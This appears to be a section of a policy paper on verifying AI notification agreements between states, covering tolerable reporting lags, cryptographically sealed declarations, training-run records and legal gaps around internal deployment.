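One way to estimate T for AI is from the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours completes about half the tasks that take such a person a working day. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the time horizon for software engineering doubles roughly every seven months. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months at an 80% success rate, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about four months.

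If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

| Time hidden | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 7 months | 3.4× | 2× |
| 12 months | 8× | 3.3× |

On the faster trend, a programme that could handle eight-hour tasks when it went quiet would handle 13-hour tasks after three months, 27-hour tasks after seven, and 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work, after a year. These are extrapolations, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short for the best models.

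Suppose a usable advantage requires a horizon eight times as long as the one at the time of the hidden event. That takes three doublings, so T is 3d. With a four-month doubling time, T is 12 months, and if the rival needs five months to respond, the tolerable lag is seven months. With a seven-month doubling time, T is 21 months and the tolerable lag is 16. Both doubling times are published estimates, and using the longer one more than doubles the tolerable lag. Nobody knows whether eight is the right multiple.

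The rival's own models also improve, so growth in the hidden programme doesn't necessarily put that programme ahead. If both sides improve at the same rate, the rival doesn't fall behind during the seven months, but its knowledge of what the other side can do becomes increasingly outdated.

### The seven-month and four-month gaps

Published comparisons of countries' models give a rough idea of how large a real lead is. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding the last day on which the best American model was no more than one point ahead of it.

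The gap varies a lot around the average because it grows every day until a better Chinese model comes out. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data still hadn't caught up with OpenAI's o3, then more than eight months old. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in a later Epoch AI dataset. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so the same method gives a gap of about five months at Kimi K2.6's release.

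The later dataset comes from Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up when it was no longer clearly worse than an earlier closed model. If the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months. This stricter figure may be more realistic, because the average difference in scores was eight points, or nearly seven months of frontier progress.

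Open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. A separate analysis of about 110 results on 17 benchmarks found them roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Some developers probably tune their models to the public questions, or fail to remove those questions from the training data. The private figure could also be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. The analysis also relied on an AI model for many decisions about which results to include. The gaps were almost the same for Chinese open-weight models alone, so a government that judges a Chinese rival by public benchmarks may overestimate its progress by several months.

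These figures compare the release dates of public models. They don't measure exposure lag, because they don't show when anyone trained a model or how long foreign governments took to find out about it. Epoch AI noted that leading closed developers don't always release their best models, so the real gap may be larger. If Beijing believes it is seven months behind, but an American company has been using an even better model internally for four months, China may really be 11 months behind.

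The gaps suggest how much a hidden programme could change. Suppose Washington is seven months ahead and a hidden Chinese project improves twice as fast as American models. In seven months, the project makes 14 months of progress while the Americans make seven, and the lead is gone. If the project took seven months to come to light, Washington would learn of it only when it had drawn level. If it took two months, Washington would still be five months ahead.

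The open-weight lag gives a rough upper limit on how long some advantages last. Once anyone can download a model as good as the hidden one, the hidden model alone no longer gives its owner an advantage. But the owner may already have used it to train a better model, or to break into computers that the victims have not yet secured.

### When silence becomes evidence

A government that has found nothing wrong after a year has some reason to relax. How much depends on how likely a hidden event was to come out. For instance, suppose the second state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival concealed a training run in January. It believes that such a run has an 80% chance of ever coming out, and that the runs that do come out take six months on average. If exposure is equally likely in every month, the share of these that are still secret after t months is e^(−t/6). The chance that a hidden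 run is still secret is therefore

S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−t/6)

The 0.2 stands for runs that never come out. If there was no hidden run, silence is certain. (This leaves out false accusations.) By Bayes' rule, the second state's suspicion after t months of silence should be

0.2 × S(t) / (0.2 × S(t) + 0.8)

| Months without exposure | Chance that a hidden run is still secret | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
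| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 69% | 15% |
| 6 | 49% | 11% |
| 12 | 31% | 7% |
| 24 | 21% | 5% |

Among 100 such rivals, 20 would have hidden a run. After a year, about 14 of those runs would have come out, leaving 86 rivals about whom nothing has surfaced. About six of those 86, or 7%, would still be hiding a run. However long the second state waits, four of the 20 runs will never come out, so its suspicion can't fall below four in 84, or just under 5%.

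If hidden runs have only a 20% chance of ever coming out, 16 of the 20 stay secret and suspicion never falls below 17%, so silence provides almost no reassurance. If the average lag is really 12 months instead of six, suspicion after a year is 11%, not 7%. Governments could easily underestimate the lag, because lags calculated from known cases tend to be too short.

With an average lag of six months, only 55% of hidden runs would surface within a seven-month limit, because some take much longer than average and a fifth never surface. When the IAEA wants a high probability of detecting missing material, it plans for 90%. No deadline could achieve that rate while a fifth of runs stay hidden, so the second state would have to make exposure more likely as well as faster.

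How much suspicion a government can accept depends on how much damage a mistake would do. If overlooking a hidden run would do ten times as much damage as an unnecessary precaution, the government should take the precaution as long as its suspicion is above 10%. In the example, suspicion falls to that level after about seven months of silence. If overlooking a run would do 25 times as much damage, the limit is 4%, and suspicion never falls that low, however long the silence lasts.

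Silence is also much stronger evidence about old events than about new ones. Suppose a year has passed without any exposure. The second state's suspicion has fallen to 7% for a run at the start of that year and 15% for one three months ago, but is still 20% for one that finished last week. If the rival has one opportunity to hide a run every three months, and the second state starts with 20% suspicion about each, the chance that at least one of the latest four was hidden is about 44%. After another year of silence it will be 44% again, because four new opportunities will have replaced the old ones.

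Late evidence can reassure a government about a rival's notices from last year, but it helps with today's only if past honesty makes present honesty more likely. After several years of accurate notices, the government might put the chance of dishonesty at each new opportunity at 10% instead of 20%. That inference is weakest when the rival's incentives have just changed.

### Different events, different deadlines

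The three quantities in the test vary so much between events that one deadline for all notices would make little sense. The lags below are rough judgements.

| Event | Why time matters | Tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| Incident that needs a joint response | The damage can spread, or the victim can blame the wrong country | Hours or days |
| Internal deployment | The model may already be helping to build its successor | Weeks or a few months |
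| Start of a large training run | The model is of little use until it is trained, but training takes only weeks or months | A few months |
| Record of past conduct | Governments need it when they renew or extend an agreement | A year or more |

Evidence that surfaces later comes too late to help a government respond to an incident. Even the attack on Hugging Face, the quickest of the 2026 incidents to become public, was over by then. If an AI agent is still moving through a hospital's network, the government of the hospital's country needs a message within hours and evidence it can check at once, such as the addresses and passwords the agent is using. An investigation months later can show whether the sender was honest, but that only helps the government judge the sender's record.

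Internal deployment allows more time because the advantage builds up gradually. In the earlier example, the rival could tolerate a seven-month delay. A cautious government would want to know sooner, because it might have underestimated how much the model speeds up research. Public releases and former employees may reveal a deployment in time, but states can't count on either. To rely on later evidence here, they would need a source that reliably reveals a deployment within a few months.

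The limit for a training run is similar if the state counts from the day the run starts. If the run takes three months and further training and testing take two, the rival has five months before the model's owner can use it. If the state counts from the end of the run, only two of those months remain.

Evidence can arrive much later when it is used to build a record of past conduct. If two governments review their agreement every three years, evidence that takes 18 months to surface can still inform the review, at least for notices from the first half of the period. The record becomes urgent only when a government is about to take a bigger risk because of it, such as accepting fewer inspections.

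### If AI speeds up AI research

Faster research shortens T, but governments may not be able to respond any faster. Under the earlier assumptions, gaining an advantage takes three doublings and responding takes five months.

| Doubling time | Time to an advantage | Tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 4 months |
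| 2 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 1.5 months | 4.5 months | None |

When the doubling time falls from four months to two, the tolerable lag falls from seven months to one. The rival might also be able to use AI to respond faster. If its response time also halved, to 2.5 months, the tolerable lag would be 3.5 months instead of one. AI could speed up the rival's own research, but it would help less with a response that depends on parliaments, allies or building power stations.

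The speed-up is most dangerous if only the hidden programme has it. Suppose its horizon doubles every h months while the rival's doubles every g months, and both start level. After L months of secrecy, its lead, measured in months of the rival's progress, is

L × (g/h − 1)

If g is four and h is two, the hidden programme gains a month's lead for every month it stays secret. If h is three, it gains a month's lead every three months.

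The evidence that such a speed-up has begun is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but in August 2026 Epoch AI's independent scores showed no recent acceleration. Anthropic can see its internal models, but it has an interest in how people view its progress. Epoch AI can mostly test only what companies release, so its scores might miss an acceleration in unreleased models.

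There is stronger evidence that AI can do parts of the work. According to IFP, Anthropic's models now clearly beat people with the same time limit on a task that involves speeding up AI training. In another experiment, on an unsolved problem in AI safety, its models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23%, with five to seven days each. Both results come from Anthropic, and success on a well-chosen problem doesn't show that the whole process of building a model is faster.

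Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. In METR's simple forecast, AI does more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. IFP points out that even full automation might only keep progress on its current trend, for example if new advances become harder to find. Progress could also stall for lack of data, or because skills learned on problems with checkable answers don't carry over to messier work.

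If research does speed up, the deadline for internal deployment will have to shorten the most, because a model that improves its successor lets its developer gain a larger lead with each month of secrecy. Even weeks could be too long, and waiting for a product release would be pointless. For incidents, the limit is already so short that the main difficulty would be how quickly people can react. Faster agents could do most of their damage before an official had read the notice.

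A record of past conduct would still be useful, but it would go out of date sooner. If a programme's time horizon doubles every four months, it will have grown eightfold by the time a notice is confirmed a year later, or 64-fold if it doubles every two months.

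## Writing notices that later evidence can confirm

Later evidence can confirm a notice only if it could also have contradicted the notice, so it cannot confirm a vague claim such as that a government's companies "continue responsible development". A receiving state can check dates and figures, but it also learns more from them about its rival's programme. States can ease this trade-off by committing to the details at once and revealing them later. States also need definitions that give companies few lawful ways to stay silent, and rules for correcting honest mistakes.

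### From a vague notice to a testable one

In the earlier example, a company in the first state completed a training run on 1 March. Its government could meet the 30-day deadline with a notice like this:

> Our companies continue to develop advanced AI responsibly and in accordance with national law.

It could instead write:

> From 1 December to 1 March, Company A trained a language model on 50,000 chips at its data centre in City B, using between 3 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On 8 March, the strongest internal version scored between 162 and 168 on the 1 March edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 10 March, about 800 employees have used the model to write code and run experiments. Nobody outside the company has access.

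| Item | Later evidence | Finding that would contradict the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of training | Former employees, technical papers, electricity records | Records show that the run began in September |
| Computing | Technical papers, published weights, number of chips at the site | A paper reports 9 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Capability | Tests of the released model | A version released in April scores 175 |
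| Internal use | Former employees, system cards, access logs | Documents show hundreds of staff using the model in January |

Belfield (2025) also lists most of these items in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, which followed up safety commitments that sixteen AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. He was writing about what companies should tell the public and their own governments before a large training run. He pointed out that readers can compare the items with one another, because the run's length, computing and amount of data should roughly fit together with the model's capability.

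The receiving state can do part of this check the day the notice arrives. Running at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 50,000 chips perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is within the declared range. If the government had reported a 20-day run, those chips could have performed no more than 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A range as wide as "more than 10²⁶ operations" would fit almost any notifiable run, but if the notice gave a single exact figure, a harmless measuring error would make it false. The capability range in the example is six points wide, about the same as the margin of error for GPT-5.6 Sol. The notice specifies an edition of the index because later revisions can change old scores.

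Each extra item in a notice gives later evidence another chance to expose a lie. If that evidence has a 30% chance of contradicting any one false item, and the items are independent, it has a 76% chance of contradicting at least one when all four are false. In practice the items are seldom independent, because one well-informed employee could expose all four.

Companies would object to sending a rival this much detail. Belfield acknowledged that competitors could use training dates and computing figures to infer release plans and costs. He suggested sharing the most sensitive details only with trusted recipients, such as the company's home government. A rival government would not qualify, so states need a way to commit to details without revealing them.

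### Sealing the details until later

A sealed declaration does this with a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from its hash, or find two texts with the same hash.

The exchange has six steps:

1. The sending state writes a full account and divides it into entries, for instance on dates, computing, capability and internal use.
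2. It adds a long random number to each entry, along with a number that the receiving state has just supplied.
3. It hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left.
4. It signs this top hash and sends it to the receiving state.
5. Months later, it reveals one entry, the numbers it added to that entry, and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the top hash.
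6. The receiving state repeats the calculation. If it gets the same top hash, the entry has not changed since the state sealed it.

If H is the hash function and h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the four entries, then

top hash = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

The sending state opens the second entry, on computing, by revealing that entry and its added numbers, plus h₁ and H(h₃, h₄). The receiving state can calculate h₂ and then the top hash, but learns nothing about the other three entries.

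The random number prevents anyone from guessing an entry from its hash. Without it, an entry that gives only a date has a few hundred plausible values, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in a fraction of a second to find the match. Including the receiving state's number shows that the sender made the commitment after receiving that number.

### The nuclear design

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a declaration in 2019 for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start. North Korea feared that the list would give the United States targets, which it could keep if the talks failed. Glaser and Philippe had noted in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017) that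 most states are reluctant to declare their warhead stocks at all.

The 2019 design divides a map of North Korea into 151,200 points, about a mile apart, and gives each point its own entry. Between 100 and 200 entries would describe real sites, and the rest would record that there was nothing to declare. North Korea would publish only the top hash, then open entries one at a time as negotiations progressed. Each entry has layers, so North Korea could reveal the type of site and keep the number of warheads sealed until just before an inspection.

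The empty entries help expose omissions. If American intelligence suspected activity at an undisclosed place, Washington could send the coordinates and North Korea would open the entry for that place. If the entry described a site, both sides would wait for the planned inspection. If it was empty, inspectors would visit to check whether the declaration had omitted one.

States could adapt the map to AI by making one entry per week for each known data centre. With 200 data centres, a year's declaration would have 10,400 entries, each recording whether the site had worked on a notifiable training run that week. If a former employee later described a run at one site in the second week of January, the receiving state could ask for the entry for that site and week. A government that had written "none" would have made a specific false claim months before it knew what the employee would reveal.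 This method would not catch runs at a secret data centre, which would have no entry.

### Why a matching hash doesn't prove honesty

A matching hash proves that the text hasn't changed, but not that the account was true or complete. If Syria had sealed its first chemical weapons declaration, the hash would have preserved the omissions that Syria later had to correct. Philippe and colleagues relied on inspections to establish truth and completeness. An AI notification agreement without inspections would have to rely on the kinds of later evidence in the table above.

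Sealing still makes lying harder, because the sender must settle every detail before it knows which evidence will surface. But a state could seal several different accounts and later open whichever one fits the evidence. The agreement would therefore have to allow only one signed declaration per period. Philippe and colleagues also suggested including the previous declaration's hash in each new one, which would prevent a state from quietly replacing an old account. A state could still refuse to open an entry or claim to have lost the text, so the agreement should treat either as a breach.

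The sender also shouldn't choose which entries to open, since it would probably pick harmless ones. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state without a treaty partner could show that some of its missile silos were empty. Public random numbers would select the silos, and satellites would photograph them. If five of 100 entries in an AI declaration were false and the receiving state opened 20 at random, it would have a 68% chance of opening at least one false entry. It would then need other evidence to tell that the entry was false.

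The cryptography is the most reliable part of the scheme. The sender could cheat by preparing a true and a false account with the same hash, but with a modern 256-bit function this would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Older functions such as SHA-1 have failed, and researchers have produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. Philippe and colleagues proposed letting each state choose a function it trusts and combining the two, so that the seal would hold if either function was secure.

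*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines sealed records with zero-knowledge proofs to reveal even less. These proofs let a state prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A state might use them to prove that its sealed computing figure was below a threshold, but the proof would still depend on the figure it had sealed.

### Training records to keep

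The receiving state would need records of the training run to check an opened entry against the company's own evidence. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a "training transcript" containing the settings (including the random numbers that started the run), the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals.

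Inspectors could then repeat a small part of the run. They would load one checkpoint, train on the recorded data up to the next one, and compare the result with the saved copy. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so they would accept a result within a set margin.

In Shavit's full system, chips would also save a hash of part of the model at random times, about once every ten days. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to explain each hash with a transcript. He estimated that finding a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes inspectors know where all the chips are and the chips have secure recording features. A notification agreement could adopt the record-keeping alone, but inspectors would lose this independent link between the transcript and the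 chips.

Storage is manageable for a single large run. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, so 500 checkpoints fill a petabyte. At an assumed $30 per terabyte, the drives would cost $30,000. Storing the records needed to resume training exactly could multiply that several times, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of training. The company could save fewer checkpoints, but inspectors would then have to repeat longer stretches of training. In Shavit's full system, companies would also need transcripts for small runs, because a hash from one chip doesn't show how large the run was.

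Secrecy is a harder problem because a transcript contains a company's most valuable data and methods. Shavit proposed using a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The company would hand over only hashes of the transcript, then load the originals into the cluster for testing. The inspectors would learn the results without seeing the records. Repeating 1% of the example run would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 46 days on 1,000 chips, so inspectors would probably repeat much less.

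Forgery is the least settled problem. A company that knows the true transcript could alter it until it passed the tests, and a state might produce a convincing fake by paying for more computing than the original run used. Researchers have already defeated an early method of checking transcripts. Shavit suggested that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, and that companies seal the settings and data before training starts, when they can't yet know what weights the run will produce. Sealing them in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data as it goes.

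These problems remained open in 2025. Baker and colleagues listed detecting forged data and code, and building trusted clusters, among the main research tasks. They described network taps that could record traffic between chips, and power meters that could show whether declared work accounts for all the electricity a data centre uses. States could retrofit some of these devices to existing data centres, but Baker and colleagues expected that states could evade the technical methods until research had advanced considerably.

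Records of a declared run also can't show that no other run took place, as Shavit acknowledged about his suggestion that companies publish hashes of their transcripts. But if a government requires companies to keep records for several years, investigators have something to examine when a tip arrives, and a sudden deletion looks suspicious.

### When the law permits silence

A company can legally withhold important information if the reporting rules don't cover what it is doing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules applied to internal deployment as of January 2026.

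| Law or bill | Where internal use can escape |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers must review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill | To "deploy" a model means to release it outside the developer's custody, so the ban on unapproved deployment can't stop internal use |
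| EU AI Act | The Act exempts some research, and companies largely judge for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment |

The Senate bill would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York's law partly solves this by making large developers register, though registration doesn't reveal which models they use internally.

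Gradual change creates another gap. Kwon and Casper described a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March, the system may be far more capable, but the company may have judged each change too small to report. Companies may also start using a model before its training ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cited Anthropic's acknowledgement that its staff had used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training. If a treaty defined internal deployment as use of the "finished" model, a company could use unfinished versions for months without having to file a notice.

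It's still unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. Pistillo's main argument for coverage is that the Act applies to systems a company puts into service for its "own use" in the EU. When a company builds its general-purpose model into such a system, the model counts as being on the market under the Act's preamble. The strongest counterargument is the exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thought this exemption was narrow and probably didn't cover research aimed at building better products. But AI research can serve both science and product development. It's also unclear what "in the Union" means for a model that only employees in California use.

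If governments built a notification agreement on these laws, they could send incomplete notices in good faith. Kwon and Casper considered two ways to make such rules clearer. A rule could apply once a company relies on a system for important work, which fits the purpose but depends on the company's own description. Or it could apply once running the model has used a fixed amount of computing, which is easier to measure but might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

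A treaty could, for example, define internal deployment as beginning when staff first use any version of a model to develop another model, or when all versions together have processed 100 billion tokens outside formal tests, whichever comes first. Counting all versions together would stop a company from avoiding the limit by making many slightly different copies.

### What companies could disclose about internal models

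Most studies count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader definition that includes any model that does important development work inside the company, even if customers can also use it. A treaty that used the usual definition would let a company avoid giving notice by selling access to one customer.

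They gave priority to four disclosures:

- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
- which safeguards apply to internal models
- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews

The difference in abilities would be the most useful of these to a rival. Tests of a later release could partly check it, but only staff or internal records could confirm the share of changes that experts review. Charnock and colleagues also listed the share of computing that goes to internal models. That figure could show that a company was speeding up its research, but they warned that disclosing it might push competitors to do the same.

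Charnock and colleagues thought that companies had little incentive to mislead in such reports, because a written record could later count against them. That may be too optimistic for states, which might gain more from secrecy and face weaker enforcement. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to check the reports without access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Pistillo reported METR's finding that these were about two months ahead of public models on average. A similar body acceptable to both states could check a notice long before a public release confirmed it.

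### Declaring past events on fixed dates

States could declare all notifiable events of the past few months on fixed dates instead of sending a notice after each event. If there were none, they would declare that too. The main advantage is that a missing declaration would be obvious on the day it was due. Charnock and colleagues thought a fixed schedule would be simpler to enforce than reports triggered by important changes, since companies wouldn't have to decide which changes were important. Large developers in California and New York must already submit quarterly summaries about internal use, and governments could follow the same calendar.

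The obvious drawback is delay. If states made declarations every three months and had a month to prepare them, events would be one to four months old when states reported them. With declarations every six months, some events would be seven months old. Four months would be far too slow for a serious incident, and too slow for internal deployment if AI research sped up. A company could also begin using a model the day after a reporting period ended, to delay its disclosure as long as possible.

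Fixed dates don't guarantee honest contents either, as the Soviet Union's yearly biological declarations showed.

Charnock and colleagues proposed reports after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. States could add sealing to such a schedule. For the run of 1 March, the first state would send a short open notice and the sealed details by 31 March, repeat the main facts in its next quarterly declaration, and open the details a year later. By then, the frontier would probably have risen by about 14 points, so the details would reveal less about current work. If some methods were still valuable, a company could ask to keep those entries closed for longer. The receiving state would know when the details were due to open, but it could confirm only those it could compare with other evidence.

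### Time to correct mistakes

An honest notice can turn out to be wrong, for example when later tests reveal an ability the company missed. States could allow corrections without penalty for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days after each notice. They could then report quickly and would have a reason to keep checking.

The objection is that a state could lie for 60 days at no risk. If its concealed model gave it an advantage within that time, the later correction would be of little use. The receiving state also couldn't treat a notice as final until the period ended. The period should therefore be much shorter than the delay the receiving state can tolerate, perhaps a few days for incidents and a month or two for training runs.

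States could limit abuse by excluding corrections that arrive after the other side has asked about the same event. This would stop a government from waiting to see whether anyone noticed before correcting a notice. But a rival could abuse the rule by asking about everything, so the agreement would have to require a specific question backed by some evidence. The sealed original would also help, because the receiving state could see exactly what the sender had changed.

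The pattern of corrections can provide evidence too. Honest measuring errors should make some runs look too large and others too small. If both kinds were equally likely, there would be a one in 256 chance that eight corrections in a row all increased the declared size. A government that kept correcting its figures upwards would therefore need to explain why. This test doesn't apply to forgotten runs, since reporting one always increases the total.

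A correction after the period could still carry a penalty, but a reduced one, since the full penalty would discourage governments from admitting mistakes. An agreement could also require the government to explain how the mistake happened and preserve the relevant records, so that the other side could judge whether carelessness or deception was more likely.
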